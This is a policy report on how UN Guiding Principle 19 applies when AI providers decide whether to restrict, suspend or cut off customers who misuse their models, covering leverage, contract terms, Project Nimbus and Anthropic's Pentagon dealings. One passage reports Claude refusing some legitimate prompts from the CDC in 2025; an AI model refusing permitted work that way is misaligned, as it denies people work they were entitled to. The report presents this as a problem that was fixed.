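# Leverage and Responsible Disengagement: When AI Providers Should Cut Off Customers under UN Guiding Principle 19

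## What does UN Guiding Principle 19 ask of companies?

UN Guiding Principle 19 is an international standard for what a company should do when it finds it is involved in human rights harm, including harm by a business partner. It is one of 31 principles in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under this principle, a company whose business partner is abusing people should use whatever influence it has to stop the abuse. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after carefully assessing how that would affect people.

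AI providers now face this problem with their customers. A provider here is a company that sells access to AI models or to the cloud services that run them, and a customer is an organisation that buys it. A provider that learns a customer is using its service to track down dissidents can limit what the customer does with the service, suspend it, or end it permanently. Principle 19 is about the closest thing there is to an agreed international method for choosing between these responses, although it was written years before anyone sold access to a large language model.

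### A standard without the force of law

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed the Guiding Principles as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011. The UN created the post because it was unclear what companies owed people. Human rights treaties bind states and generally place no direct legal duties on companies. Over six years, Ruggie's project held 47 consultations and expert meetings, and a draft posted online in 2010 drew thousands of responses from more than 100 countries. The UN Human Rights Council, an intergovernmental body, endorsed the final text in June 2011.

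The UN Guiding Principles have three parts, which cover states' duty to protect people against abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' need for access to a remedy. Principle 19 is in the part on companies. A short commentary follows each principle, and the commentary on Principle 19 contains nearly all the practical instruction.

The Guiding Principles are not binding law. States cannot ratify them as they would a treaty, and they create no new legal obligations. Yet in the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), the UN human rights office answers "No" to whether they are just voluntary. It points out that many countries' laws already contain parts of the responsibility, that companies write it into contracts which courts can enforce, and that employees, investors and the public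 can punish a company that ignores it. This is a fair account, but where no such law or contract applies, a company does nothing illegal merely by disregarding Principle 19.

The responsibility covers every company, of any size and in any industry, wherever it operates and whatever local law requires. Obeying local law is not enough if that law is weak or nobody enforces it. When local law conflicts with human rights, a company should honour the rights as far as it can and be able to show its efforts, for instance by protesting against a government demand or seeking an exemption. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide that the UN prepared with Ruggie, explains that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset, so a company cannot make up for failing to respect them by doing good elsewhere.

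### Cause, contribute, directly linked

Under the Guiding Principles, an action harms someone's human rights when it removes or reduces that person's ability to enjoy them. These rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two UN covenants of 1966 and the core labour conventions. Companies are supposed to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding such harms, acting on them, tracking the results and reporting on them. Principle 19 covers how companies should act on the harms they find.

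Part of Principle 19 is about a company's internal organisation. Someone at the right level must be responsible for each problem and have the budget and authority to deal with it. The 2012 guide gives a practical reason for this. In a large company, the people who assess human rights harm tend to work separately from the people who run the activities and relationships that produce it, so the company can easily fail to act on the assessors' findings.

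What the company should then do depends on how it is involved and on how much influence it has. There are three ways to be involved, and the guide has everyday examples of each:

- A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers because of their race *causes* a harm.
- A company *contributes* to a harm if it changes an order at the last minute, leaves the deadline and the price as they were, and so pushes its supplier into breaking labour standards.
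- A clothing retailer is *directly linked* to a harm if its supplier breaks their contract and farms out the embroidery to children working at home.

The phrase "directly linked" is slightly misleading. The harm is linked to the company's own products, services or operations through another party, which can be several steps down a supply chain. The company may not have contributed to the abuse or known about it, but it still has to act once it finds out.

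The line between contributing and being directly linked is harder to draw. It also matters more, because of the two, only a contributor owes the victims a remedy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a parallel standard, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The updated commentary on the guidelines (OECD, 2023) excludes trivial help and counts only a substantial contribution, meaning that the company's activity causes, facilitates or incentivises the other party's harm.

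A company's position can also change over time. The OECD warns in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that a company may move from direct linkage to contribution if it keeps buying from an abusive supplier and does nothing about the abuse.

### What the company should do

A company that causes a harm should stop it. A company that contributes to a harm should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm as far as possible. Both should also help repair the damage, for example by apologizing, compensating victims or restoring what they lost.

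Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. It can come from contract terms, how much of the other party's business the company accounts for, the promise of future orders, or the damage a public break would do to the other party's reputation. A company may also be able to gain leverage by bringing in other businesses or a government.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility to respond to harm depends on its involvement, even if it has little leverage. Leverage only affects how it can respond. A small firm with no leverage over an abusive partner still has to do something about the connection, though it has fewer options.

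The directly linked company has the most difficult decision, since the harm is not its own and it cannot simply switch it off. Four factors bear on what it should do:

- how much leverage it has over the other party
- how crucial the relationship is to its own business
- how severe the abuse is
- whether ending the relationship would itself harm people's human rights

There is no formula for combining them, but the commentary does set out an order of steps. A company with leverage should use it, and one without enough should try to get more, perhaps by offering the other party training or other incentives, or by working with others. If it still cannot prevent or reduce the harm, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of how that would affect people's rights. The more complicated the situation, the stronger the case for taking independent expert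 advice.

"Consider" is a weak verb, since a company could presumably consider leaving for years. The 2012 guide is firmer when a company could manage without the relationship and has used its leverage without success. The company should then take steps to end the relationship. If it never had leverage and could not build any, it need only consider ending it. The guide doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that a partner who carries on under real pressure has shown that it will not change, and there is less evidence of this when the company could never press the partner.

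A relationship is crucial if it provides something essential to the company's business for which no reasonable alternative source exists. This definition fits suppliers better than paying customers. A company in a crucial relationship may stay even after its efforts fail, but the worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. Nobody has specified how many days or months it can wait.

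The commentary to Principle 14 defines severity by scale, scope and "irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as the one they were in before. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it does this. Any one of the three criteria is enough to make a harm severe. A killing is severe even if there is only one victim. A welfare system that wrongly cuts off aid to thousands of families may be severe mainly because it affects so many people, even if the government can later repay some of them.

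In the UN's approach, severity comes first, and probability mostly helps decide the order in which companies address harms. Companies usually think about risk differently, and a terrible but unlikely outcome can end up near the bottom of their list. A company that cannot address everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to repair if it waited.

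A company that stays in the relationship while the abuse continues should be able to show that it is still working to reduce the harm, and it should be prepared to accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences of the connection. The legal consequences can be serious. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and international criminal courts have mostly treated knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime as aiding and abetting it. Companies should therefore treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses, such as torture or summary executions, as a matter of legal compliance. Armed conflict raises that risk, so it calls for more thorough checks, known as heightened due diligence.

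It is much easier to avoid a bad business relationship than to deal with one that already exists. If a prospective partner has a record of abuse, the company should first work out whether it could prevent a repeat in connection with its own products or services, and try to secure the necessary leverage in the contract. If it could not prevent a repeat, or if the risk to people is too high, the guide advises against entering the relationship. The OECD similarly notes that sellers may find it harder to see or influence what happens once a product has left their hands, so the checks before and at the point of sale matter more.

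### Continue, suspend or leave

The UN commentary is mostly about whether to end a relationship. The OECD's 2023 commentary lists more responses. A company can continue the relationship while it works to reduce the harm, or suspend the relationship during that work. As a last resort, it can disengage if its attempts have failed, if it judges that no attempt is feasible, or if the harm is severe enough.

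Suspension is a useful middle option. It stops the company's involvement for the time being and gives the other party a reason to change, since service can resume if it does. On a natural reading, the last ground for disengaging means that a company facing a sufficiently severe harm can leave without first going through a series of failed warnings.

Still, the OECD considers continuing a relationship often better than ending it where a company can show real improvement or a realistic prospect of it. A company that does leave should do so responsibly, which includes consulting the people with a stake in the decision, in good time and where possible, and taking reasonable measures to prevent or reduce the harm its departure causes. In this report, "responsible disengagement" means leaving in that way, whether the company withdraws from all or part of a relationship.

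The OECD's 2026 guidance applies the same list to AI but acknowledges that the full implications of disengagement in AI need more research and consultation. It mainly discusses businesses that cannot leave their AI supplier because so few companies develop general-purpose models. It gives less attention to suppliers deciding whether to cut off a customer.

### What an AI provider can switch off

Some customers connect their own software to a provider's models through an API and typically pay by use, while others negotiate an enterprise contract for a whole organisation. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that payment by use brought in about $3.8 billion of the nearly $4.6 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earned in 2025. Many customers buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from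 Anthropic. These companies resell it through their own cloud accounts, bill the customer and keep a fee. Such sales produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships*.

Refusing a request is a much smaller step than cutting off a customer. When a model declines a request or a filter blocks the answer, the account stays open and the customer can immediately send another request. A cut-off (a suspension or termination) stops the customer's harmless uses along with the harmful ones, and it can take down products that the customer's own users rely on. Many measures fall between the two. The OECD lists hourly limits on how much a system produces, filters on its output, and bans on particular uses in particular settings. A provider that relies on such measures is still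 in the relationship, so under Principle 19 it still has to show that it is working to reduce the harm.

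## When is an AI provider involved in harm done by its customer?

When a customer misuses a model, the provider seldom causes the harm in the Guiding Principles' sense, which requires that the provider's own conduct be enough to produce it. In an example from the OECD's AI guidance, a company does cause harm, without misconduct by anyone else, when it trains a model on private data that users typed in, does not properly tell them, and fails to stop the model from leaking the data in its answers.

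In cases of misuse, someone other than the provider makes the harmful decision. Suppose a firm builds a tenant-screening tool on a provider's model and uses it to reject applicants with foreign names. The firm causes the discrimination, and the provider is directly linked to it because its model did the screening. If the provider also did something that made the discrimination more likely, or ignored a risk it should have noticed, it has probably contributed to the harm.

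A provider may also not be involved in the harm. In 2017, OHCHR, the UN human rights office, advised the campaign group BankTrack in writing that doing business with an abusive company does not by itself create a direct link. The harm must be linked to the product or service provided. If a tenant-screening firm underpays its cleaners, the AI provider is not linked to that harm just because it sold the firm access to a model.

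A provider that contributes to harm must stop contributing, however little leverage it has over the customer. It doesn't need the customer's agreement, because the contribution is its own conduct, such as building a feature or leaving off a filter. It also owes the victims a share of the remedy that matches its part in the harm. A provider that is only linked to the harm must instead decide what to do by weighing the four factors in the commentary to Principle 19.

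A provider can sometimes stop contributing to harm without cutting off the customer. If it contributed by building a harmful feature, it can withdraw the feature. It may then be only linked to whatever harm remains, in which case the four factors apply. But if the whole service is the contribution, as with a system the provider designed for spying on dissidents, the provider can stop contributing only by ending the service.

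### What Ruggie told the banks

Banks debated this question before AI providers had to. Like an AI provider, a bank sells services with many uses to many customers, and most of that use is harmless. The Thun Group of Banks (January 2017), which included UBS, Barclays and Deutsche Bank, published a discussion paper on how the Guiding Principles apply to corporate and investment banking. The group argued that a bank would generally cause or contribute to harm only through its own activities, such as how it treats its staff, and that it was at most linked to harm done by a client.

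The Thun Group of Banks' *Implications of UNGPs 13b and 17* (2017) also sorts loans by "proximity", meaning how directly the bank's product or service is linked to the harm. It rates a loan for a particular project as high proximity, and a general corporate loan, which the client can spend as it likes, as low proximity and so needing less checking.

John Ruggie, who had drafted the Guiding Principles, replied in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper* (2017) that the Principles gave no basis for the banks' reading. He described a continuum between contributing to harm and being linked to it. A company's position on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were.

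His example was a general corporate loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuse. The bank should investigate very thoroughly and, if it still decides to lend, impose strict conditions. If it lends without doing either, it contributes to the abuse, even though it didn't tie the money to a particular prison.

Ruggie also found it odd that the banks in the group's seven hypothetical cases acted much as they would if they thought they could be contributors. They gathered information, pressed their clients and turned down deals, and one lost a deal because it asked tough questions. Whether a bank could be called a contributor therefore made little difference to its behavior, but it mattered a great deal to victims, because a bank that can never contribute to a client's abuse never owes them a remedy. The paper did not discuss remedy at all.

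Twelve days later, Ruggie (2017), in *John Ruggie clarifies key terms of UN Guiding Principles*, objected to other new vocabulary, including the suggestion that a company's "benefits" affect whether it is linked to a harm. On his view, revenue from an abusive customer does not link an AI provider to the abuse.

### What turns linkage into contribution

OHCHR explained the continuum in more detail and described two ways a bank can contribute to harm done by a client. One is to incentivise the harm through a specific act or decision, such as recommending cost cuts on a construction project that are likely to destroy the livelihoods of people nearby. An AI provider would do something similar if its sales staff showed a police force how to raise its arrest numbers by lowering the score at which the software flags someone.

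The other way is to facilitate the harm by adding to the conditions that make it possible. Merely selling a useful service does not count. A bank facilitates harm if it knows, or should know, that a client or project carries a human rights risk and does nothing to get the client to reduce it. Most of the hard AI cases probably depend on this test.

A provider can be involved in harm without knowing about the actual abuse if it should have known about the risk. The OECD lists uses that existing rules tend to treat as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. A provider that sells a model for one of these uses can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, the OECD also expects companies to look for foreseeable misuse by customers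 and accepts that a company can contribute to harm done by individual users.

Two examples in the OECD's AI guidance show how much the seller's knowledge matters. In both, a company sells software that watches workers through cameras, emails and chat messages and flags those who often speak badly of their employer. The seller contributes to the harm when the buyer is a warehouse operator that has reportedly been in trouble for illegal union-busting and uses the software to help decide whom to fire for organising a union. It does not contribute when an academic institution buys the software for a study of productivity but also secretly uses it to monitor its own employees.

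The software is equally intrusive in both cases and lacks the same safeguards. The cases differ in what the buyer said it would do and whether its record gave any reason to doubt that. This seems fair to sellers, but a customer who lies convincingly can keep its provider in the milder category, at least until the provider finds out.

**Custom engineering and support.** A provider that adapts a model to a customer's task does more to enable whatever the customer does with it. Its engineers also see the data, hear what the customer wants and watch the system work, so the provider can't easily claim ignorance later. But custom work doesn't automatically contribute to harm. Engineers may reduce the risk by adding a human check or a record of every search.

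A provider whose safeguards fail has not necessarily contributed to the harm. OHCHR ties contribution to what a company did or failed to do, because otherwise a bank would contribute to every harm connected with its services, no matter how hard it tried to prevent them. A provider is therefore only linked to the harm if it had sensible filters and a determined customer got around them. It is in a worse position if it never tested its filters against an obvious kind of abuse, or if it has a good usage policy that its sales staff ignore.

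A company linked to a harm can become a contributor if it knows about the harm and continues to do nothing. OHCHR's examples of reasonable steps for banks include raising the matter with the client's board, enlisting other banks, and making further finance conditional on a correction. A few weeks of inaction might be tolerable when a chatbot gives some customers worse service than others, but not when people are being tortured.

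A provider can also become less involved over time. The OECD notes that a company's involvement may change as its precautions lower the risk. A provider that adds a missing safeguard may stop contributing to future harm, although it would still owe something to the people already hurt.

### Are general-purpose suppliers only linked?

There is a reasonable case that a company selling a general-purpose model should almost always count as only linked to harm done by its customers. It trains one model for a vast number of uses, most of which it will never hear about, and the customer decides what to do with it. OHCHR accepts that banks may be only linked to many of the harms connected with their services, and it calls finance an important service to commerce that isn't inherently problematic. Much the same is true of a model that summarises documents.

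BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on human rights, gives this view some technical support in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). The report divides the industry into data suppliers, developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products run on), developers who build products on those models, businesses that deploy the products, and individual users. It argues that fully reducing the risks at the foundation-model stage may be neither possible nor appropriate, since nobody yet knows what people will use the model for. Preventing a chatbot from producing hate speech, for example, may take new filters in the product, further training of the model and cleaner training data, and different companies may control each of these. The technical point is sound, although BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft,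 which have an interest in the answer.

The argument is a reasonable starting assumption, but it does not always hold, because it relies on what a company knows when it trains a model. By the time the company signs a contract with a particular customer, it may know the customer's name, business, record and plans. The loan in Ruggie's prison example was about as general-purpose as a product can be, and it could still make the bank a contributor to harm. BSR also notes that one company can fill several roles, as OpenAI does. A provider that sells and customises its own model therefore cannot excuse a sale by pointing to what it did not know when it developed the model.

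A provider's contribution to harm seems better judged by what it did about a risk it knew of than by whether a competitor would have made the sale. A provider could argue that if a customer can switch to an equally good model within a day, its sale hardly makes the abuse more likely, and the OECD counts only substantial contributions. This argument has some force when the provider's part is small and routine. But if every provider could use it, a police force could buy from five of them in turn and none would have contributed to the abuse.

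### What the provider cannot see

AI providers often know little about their customers. Many customers sign up online and never speak to an employee, and others buy through a cloud company. BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* observes that technology companies that sell through partners often don't fully know who buys their products or how the buyers use them. BSR says the sales partners have to check for human rights risks too.

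B-Tech, the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) project on technology companies, expects companies to look for human rights risks even when all sorts of institutions and individuals can use their products almost anywhere. Its *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) recommends that these companies consider every human right and every stage of their business, from design and promotion to licensing and use. They should then concentrate on the harms that would be most serious, widespread or lasting, and talk to the people concerned.

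For a provider with a million accounts, this means checking every account lightly and a few thoroughly. The OECD takes the same approach to general-purpose AI, where a company might be linked to harms through thousands of customers.

A provider also benefits from knowing who the customer is, whatever the customer says it will do. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Products and Services* cites the military coup in Myanmar to show that some customers are dangerous to deal with even if they aren't under sanctions and the product has no connection to any harm. This goes further than OHCHR's test, under which a company without such a connection isn't linked to the harm. Still, a provider that knows it is selling to a violent regime has a reason to look more closely at what the regime is buying.

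The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, studied governments and companies that buy and use AI without developing it. Its *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) therefore applies to providers only indirectly. The experts found that long, international AI supply chains make it unclear who is responsible for a harm, and that some companies try to pass the responsibility on. Spain's national football league, for instance, was fined for allegedly failing to assess the privacy risks of biometric identification in stadiums. The league objected that it was not the one processing the biometric data.

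The experts also accept AI screening of business partners for human rights problems as a starting point, but they insist that a company cannot outsource its responsibility to AI. This matters for AI providers because they have too many accounts for employees to review and could use their own AI to do it.

BSR found that the businesses closest to a particular use of AI are often best placed to notice its dangers, but many are small and lack the money or technical skill to deal with them. Large developers are more likely to have both. BSR therefore wants the companies along the chain to share information. If a remedy requires several of them, a single point of contact should coordinate it so that victims are not sent from one company to the next.

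A provider that did not see an abuse is therefore only partly excused. OHCHR does not assume that a company has failed just because outsiders spotted a problem first, provided the company can show it took reasonable steps to look. Some limits on monitoring are desirable, because a provider that read every conversation would invade the privacy of many innocent people. But a provider that promises not to look at how a customer uses a model ought to ask that customer harder questions before the sale.

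### Three customers compared

The following customers are hypothetical, and all three use the same underlying model.

| | Self-service account | Police analytics vendor | Interior ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it buys | The standard model, through an API | The standard model, under an enterprise contract | A custom version trained on intercepted messages, plus two of the provider's engineers in its offices |
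| What it tells the provider | It writes advertisements | It ranks addresses for police patrols | It looks for extremists |
| What the provider does | Runs its usual filters, which it has tested | Reviews the sale, forbids arrests based on the rankings and requires tests for racial bias | Trains the system and keeps improving it |
| What goes wrong | The account holder gets around the filters and sends journalists hundreds of threats | One police force uses the rankings to search the same minority families again and again | Police jail opposition activists whom the system flagged |

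The provider is directly linked to the threats from the self-service account because its model wrote them. It did not contribute to them, because it had no reason to suspect this customer and had taken reasonable precautions. That would change if a journalist sent it the messages, with enough detail to find the account, and it did nothing for two months. The provider could also be contributing before anyone complained about this account if it had known for half a year that its filters missed this kind of threat and had not fixed them.

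The provider is also directly linked to the police searches, though this is a much closer call. It never dealt with the police force that carried them out, but a provider can be directly linked to harm done by parties beyond its immediate customer. The provider also knew that the use was dangerous, and it responded with a review and conditions. Without the review and conditions, it would be contributing to the harm, even if the model, the price and the searches were all the same. It would also be contributing if the vendor failed a test for racial bias and the provider renewed the contract anyway.

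Some people would say this provider is already contributing to the harm. The Working Group considers predictive policing fundamentally incompatible with human rights and wants governments to agree on a ban. If the Working Group is right, perhaps no conditions of sale are adequate and the only reasonable step is to refuse to sell. Governments have not agreed on a ban, so linkage is still the better classification, but a cautious provider would not rely on that classification for long.

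The provider is contributing to the jailing of the activists but not causing it, since the ministry chooses the targets and the police make the arrests. It is contributing because it built the system for a purpose that was likely to lead to abuse, for a customer with the power to imprison people, and its staff were there while the jailing happened. A contractual promise by the ministry to respect human rights would barely help. The provider has to withdraw its engineers and shut down the custom model, even if it has no influence over the ministry, and it should help provide a remedy for the people in jail.

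OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* criticises the OECD's guidance for not addressing the possibility that repressive governments will use and misuse AI. The nearest example in the guidance is a private employer with a warehouse.

The provider might be only linked to the harm if it had built the ministry a model for sorting visa enquiries and a police unit had secretly copied it to look for activists. This resembles the case of the academic institution. But the claim to be only linked would be weak if the ministry had been jailing its critics for years, and it would fail if the provider's engineers had seen lists of activists on their screens and said nothing.

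A provider can also be involved in several harms in different ways. If its engineers left the intercepted messages on an unprotected server and strangers read them, the provider would have caused a privacy violation as well as contributing to the arrests.

Disputes over these classifications are supposed to go to dialogue with the people affected or to a legitimate complaints process. Until then, the provider largely decides for itself how it is involved. OHCHR expects a company that denies contributing to a harm to cooperate in good faith with such a process, but not to provide a remedy unless a court or another binding procedure orders it to. Providers therefore have a financial reason to conclude that they are only linked to the harm.

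## What leverage does an AI provider have over a customer?

An AI provider sells to the customer, so its main threat is to withhold something the customer wants, and it loses revenue if it carries the threat out. A company that buys from an abusive supplier can instead threaten to spend its money elsewhere. But an AI provider can often change its product while the customer is using it, which few other sellers can do.

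According to B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use*, a technology company should both press whoever is causing a harm and take all reasonable steps to keep its own design, promotion, selling and licensing from contributing to one. Much of a provider's leverage therefore depends on choices it makes before any customer has done anything wrong.

### Contract terms

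A usage policy gives a provider leverage because customers agree to follow it as a condition of service. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), breaking the company's rules or getting around its safeguards "may mean you lose access to our systems or experience other penalties". OpenAI also forbids using its services to interfere with people's exercise of human rights, a ban broad enough to cover most of the abuses that Principle 19 addresses.

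An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* lets the company suspend a customer, or just one of the customer's end users, if the law requires it or if there are repeated or serious violations of its policies. OpenAI may also suspend them to prevent a security problem or any other "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself, its services or a third party. This last ground is probably the most useful for human rights, because a third party can be someone who has never used the service, and OpenAI doesn't have to show that the customer broke a rule. The company promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer and let it fix the problem first. If OpenAI relies instead on an ordinary breach of contract, the customer has 30 days after written notice to fix the breach.

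*OpenAI Terms of Use*, a ConductAtlas web page that compares companies' terms, quotes Google's terms for its Gemini models. Google may "suspend or terminate your access to our generative AI services" if a user breaks its policies, and in severe or repeated cases it may do the same to the user's whole Google Account. Someone who keeps their email and files with Google has much more to lose than someone who only uses a model. A company that sells many services therefore has extra leverage, but can also do far more damage than the abuse calls for.

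Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reserves the right to investigate suspected violations and to remove or disable the offending resources, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*. Its AI policy prohibits unlawful tracking and identification of people, and requires customers whose decisions affect fundamental rights to evaluate the risks and arrange human oversight. AWS can therefore ask these customers whether they have done both. Such a customer has broken the policy if it never evaluated the risks, even if nobody can prove that it abused anyone.

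Anthropic's users agree not to use Claude for certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Providers also require customers to enforce rules on their own users. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, a customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through a product it has built, and must not let them break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can therefore press a vendor of police software about the conduct of a police force that OpenAI has never dealt with.

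All these terms allow a provider to act, but that isn't quite the same as having leverage. A customer that has broken the rules for two years without hearing from the provider has little reason to believe a warning.

### Limits built into the service

A provider can also make an abuse harder to carry out, whether or not the customer agrees to stop. If it caps a customer at 1,000 requests an hour, analysing one message from each of a million people would take about six weeks, while a firm that screens a few hundred tenants a day wouldn't notice the cap. Rate caps therefore work best against abuses that depend on volume, and don't stop someone from tracking a single journalist.

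Disabling a feature is more precise. A provider could turn off image analysis for a customer that is identifying protesters in photographs but still let it translate documents. Training a model to refuse certain requests is more precise still, but the model generally has no information beyond the request. A request to rank addresses looks harmless even if the police will use the ranking to search the same families every week.

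Limits like these also block legitimate users. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of the model. Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A provider that relies on refusals needs a quick way to make exceptions for customers with good reasons for asking.

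### Price, support and information

Price is weak leverage on its own, because a customer that can afford a higher price will pay it and carry on, and the provider will earn more from the abuse. A discount that depends on passing an independent audit each year is more promising. Renewal dates also give a provider leverage. Under OpenAI's Business Terms, a subscription renews automatically unless one side gives at least 30 days' notice, so OpenAI can ask for better terms at each renewal without accusing the customer of a breach.

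Support is often worth more to a customer than a discount. If a customer depends on the provider's engineers, withdrawing them slows the customer's project and ends the provider's most direct involvement in it. A provider can also withhold early access to its next model.

None of this helps much if the provider doesn't know about the abuse. A provider that can describe an abuse in detail has far more leverage than one that has only heard a rumour, because the customer can't just deny it. Usage data can show, for example, a sudden jump in volume or repeated attempts to get around a filter. OpenAI's Business Terms allow the company to use customers' content to enforce its policies, though not to improve its services.

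A provider can also ask the customer to investigate misuse. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, the administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise account may be able to see how people in their organisation use the service and suspend individual users. They can then find the person responsible without OpenAI reading everyone's conversations. This only works if the administrators aren't involved in the misuse.

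### Joint action

One provider's refusal has little effect on a customer if another provider will take its business, so providers have more leverage when they act together. For example, they could agree on minimum terms for police customers or publicly support one another when a customer retaliates.

It is harder for AI providers to act together against a particular customer. OpenAI's Business Terms treat customer content as confidential, and OpenAI generally can't share it with a third party unless the agreement allows this or the law requires it. OpenAI might therefore have proof of an abuse that it can't show to Google. A provider could address this by reserving the right in its contract to share evidence of serious abuse. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may also breach competition law, so they need legal advice first.

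Civil society groups can supply information that usage data leaves out, because victims are more likely to talk to a local human rights group than to an American software company. A group that publishes its findings also puts pressure on the customer. Government sanctions are the strongest tool. They require every provider under that government's laws to stop selling to the customer, so no provider loses business to a domestic rival by complying.

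### Steps short of a cut-off

A provider can try several things before it suspends a customer such as the firm described earlier, whose tenant-screening tool rejects applicants with foreign names.

| Step | What the provider does | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks how the firm uses the model and how often it rejects applicants from different groups | A firm that never checked for discrimination may find it and fix it |
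| Warning | Names the rule the firm is breaking and sets a deadline | Managers who ignored the problem now risk losing the service |
| Conditions | Lets the firm continue only if it tests for bias and a person reviews every rejection | The firm makes its decisions differently, and the provider can check the results |
| Action against one end user | Suspends a landlord who told the tool to avoid foreign names | That landlord loses the tool while the others keep it |
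| Restriction | Blocks the scoring of applicants but still allows the firm to summarise leases | The firm has to give up automated scoring or find another model |

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, can take a similar range of measures against content it hosts. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes its policy, which begins with "asking the relevant User for collaboration or modifications to the Content". Hugging Face can also make the content less prominent, label it as unsuitable for some audiences or remove it.

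The tenant-screening firm probably wants to obey the law, so an inquiry or a warning may well work. A customer that intends the harm may treat an inquiry as a tip-off, delete its records and move the work to another account, so the provider should save its own evidence before asking any questions. The provider also doesn't have to take the steps in order. If people are in danger, it can restrict the service immediately and investigate while the restriction is in place. If none of this works, it has to decide whether to end the relationship.

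### What weakens leverage, and what to do before signing

Providers often can't see what a customer is doing, but they may still know what the customer's data is for. A Guardian investigation, summarised by Biometric Update, found that an Israeli military department uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to AWS in early 2024 to use Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. AWS said it can't see what customers run on its cloud, but the department had told Amazon beforehand that it intended to use Rekognition for a facial recognition project. Soldiers also reportedly worked from AWS's Tel Aviv offices while exploring possible uses of facial recognition in Gaza. AWS described these visits as routine. The findings don't establish that anyone broke Amazon's policies.

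A provider can write the permitted purposes into the contract and require the customer to report any new ones. If the work is too secret for the provider to monitor, the customer can keep logs for an independent inspector to read. The military version of Claude, for instance, records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic and the customer could have agreed that an inspector with a security clearance would review them and tell Anthropic if something was badly wrong.

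Resellers are another problem, because they stand between the provider and the customer. OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling access to their accounts, but large cloud companies resell models with the developer's permission. A developer should make its usage policy part of the reseller's contracts with customers. It should also require the reseller to identify high-risk customers, and to suspend one when the developer has good reason to ask.

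A provider has even less control over a model that runs on the customer's own secure systems. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the US military, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It can only supply a replacement. The provider's remaining leverage comes mostly from its control over future versions, so it should avoid promising them unconditionally. A licence that expires after a year would also help, although a customer willing to break its contract could keep running the model.

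A customer's ability to switch to a competitor is the weakness in a provider's leverage that the provider can do least about alone. Google employees asked their company to give Israel's defence ministry more access to its AI tools after the October 2023 attacks, according to Washington Post reporting covered in Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*. One of them reportedly warned that the ministry might turn to Amazon instead. A salesperson with that worry won't insist on strict conditions. It would help if providers shared minimum terms and if the decision didn't rest with people whose pay depends on the sale.

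A contract can stop a provider from using its leverage. Israel's government signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract, with Google and Amazon in 2021, and journalists reported on its terms in October 2025. According to *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), documents about the contract describe provisions meant to stop the companies from withdrawing services even when Israeli use breaks their ordinary rules. If that is right, Google and Amazon still have usage policies but have given up the main penalty for breaking them. Biometric Update treats it as an open question whether AWS can enforce its policies against military customers under Nimbus.

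Governments have a fair reason to want such terms, since a foreign company could otherwise cut off services that their hospitals or tax system rely on. A provider could meet that concern by promising continuity for named civilian services and keeping the right to suspend everything else. It could also offer a long notice period, with an exception for grave abuses. If the customer refuses any exception, the provider should assume it will have no real leverage after signing and decide whether to sell on that basis.

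### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer can also have more power than its provider. In 2026, Anthropic tried to hold the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to two limits on its use of Claude. The California court's order describes what happened in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill people without human control.

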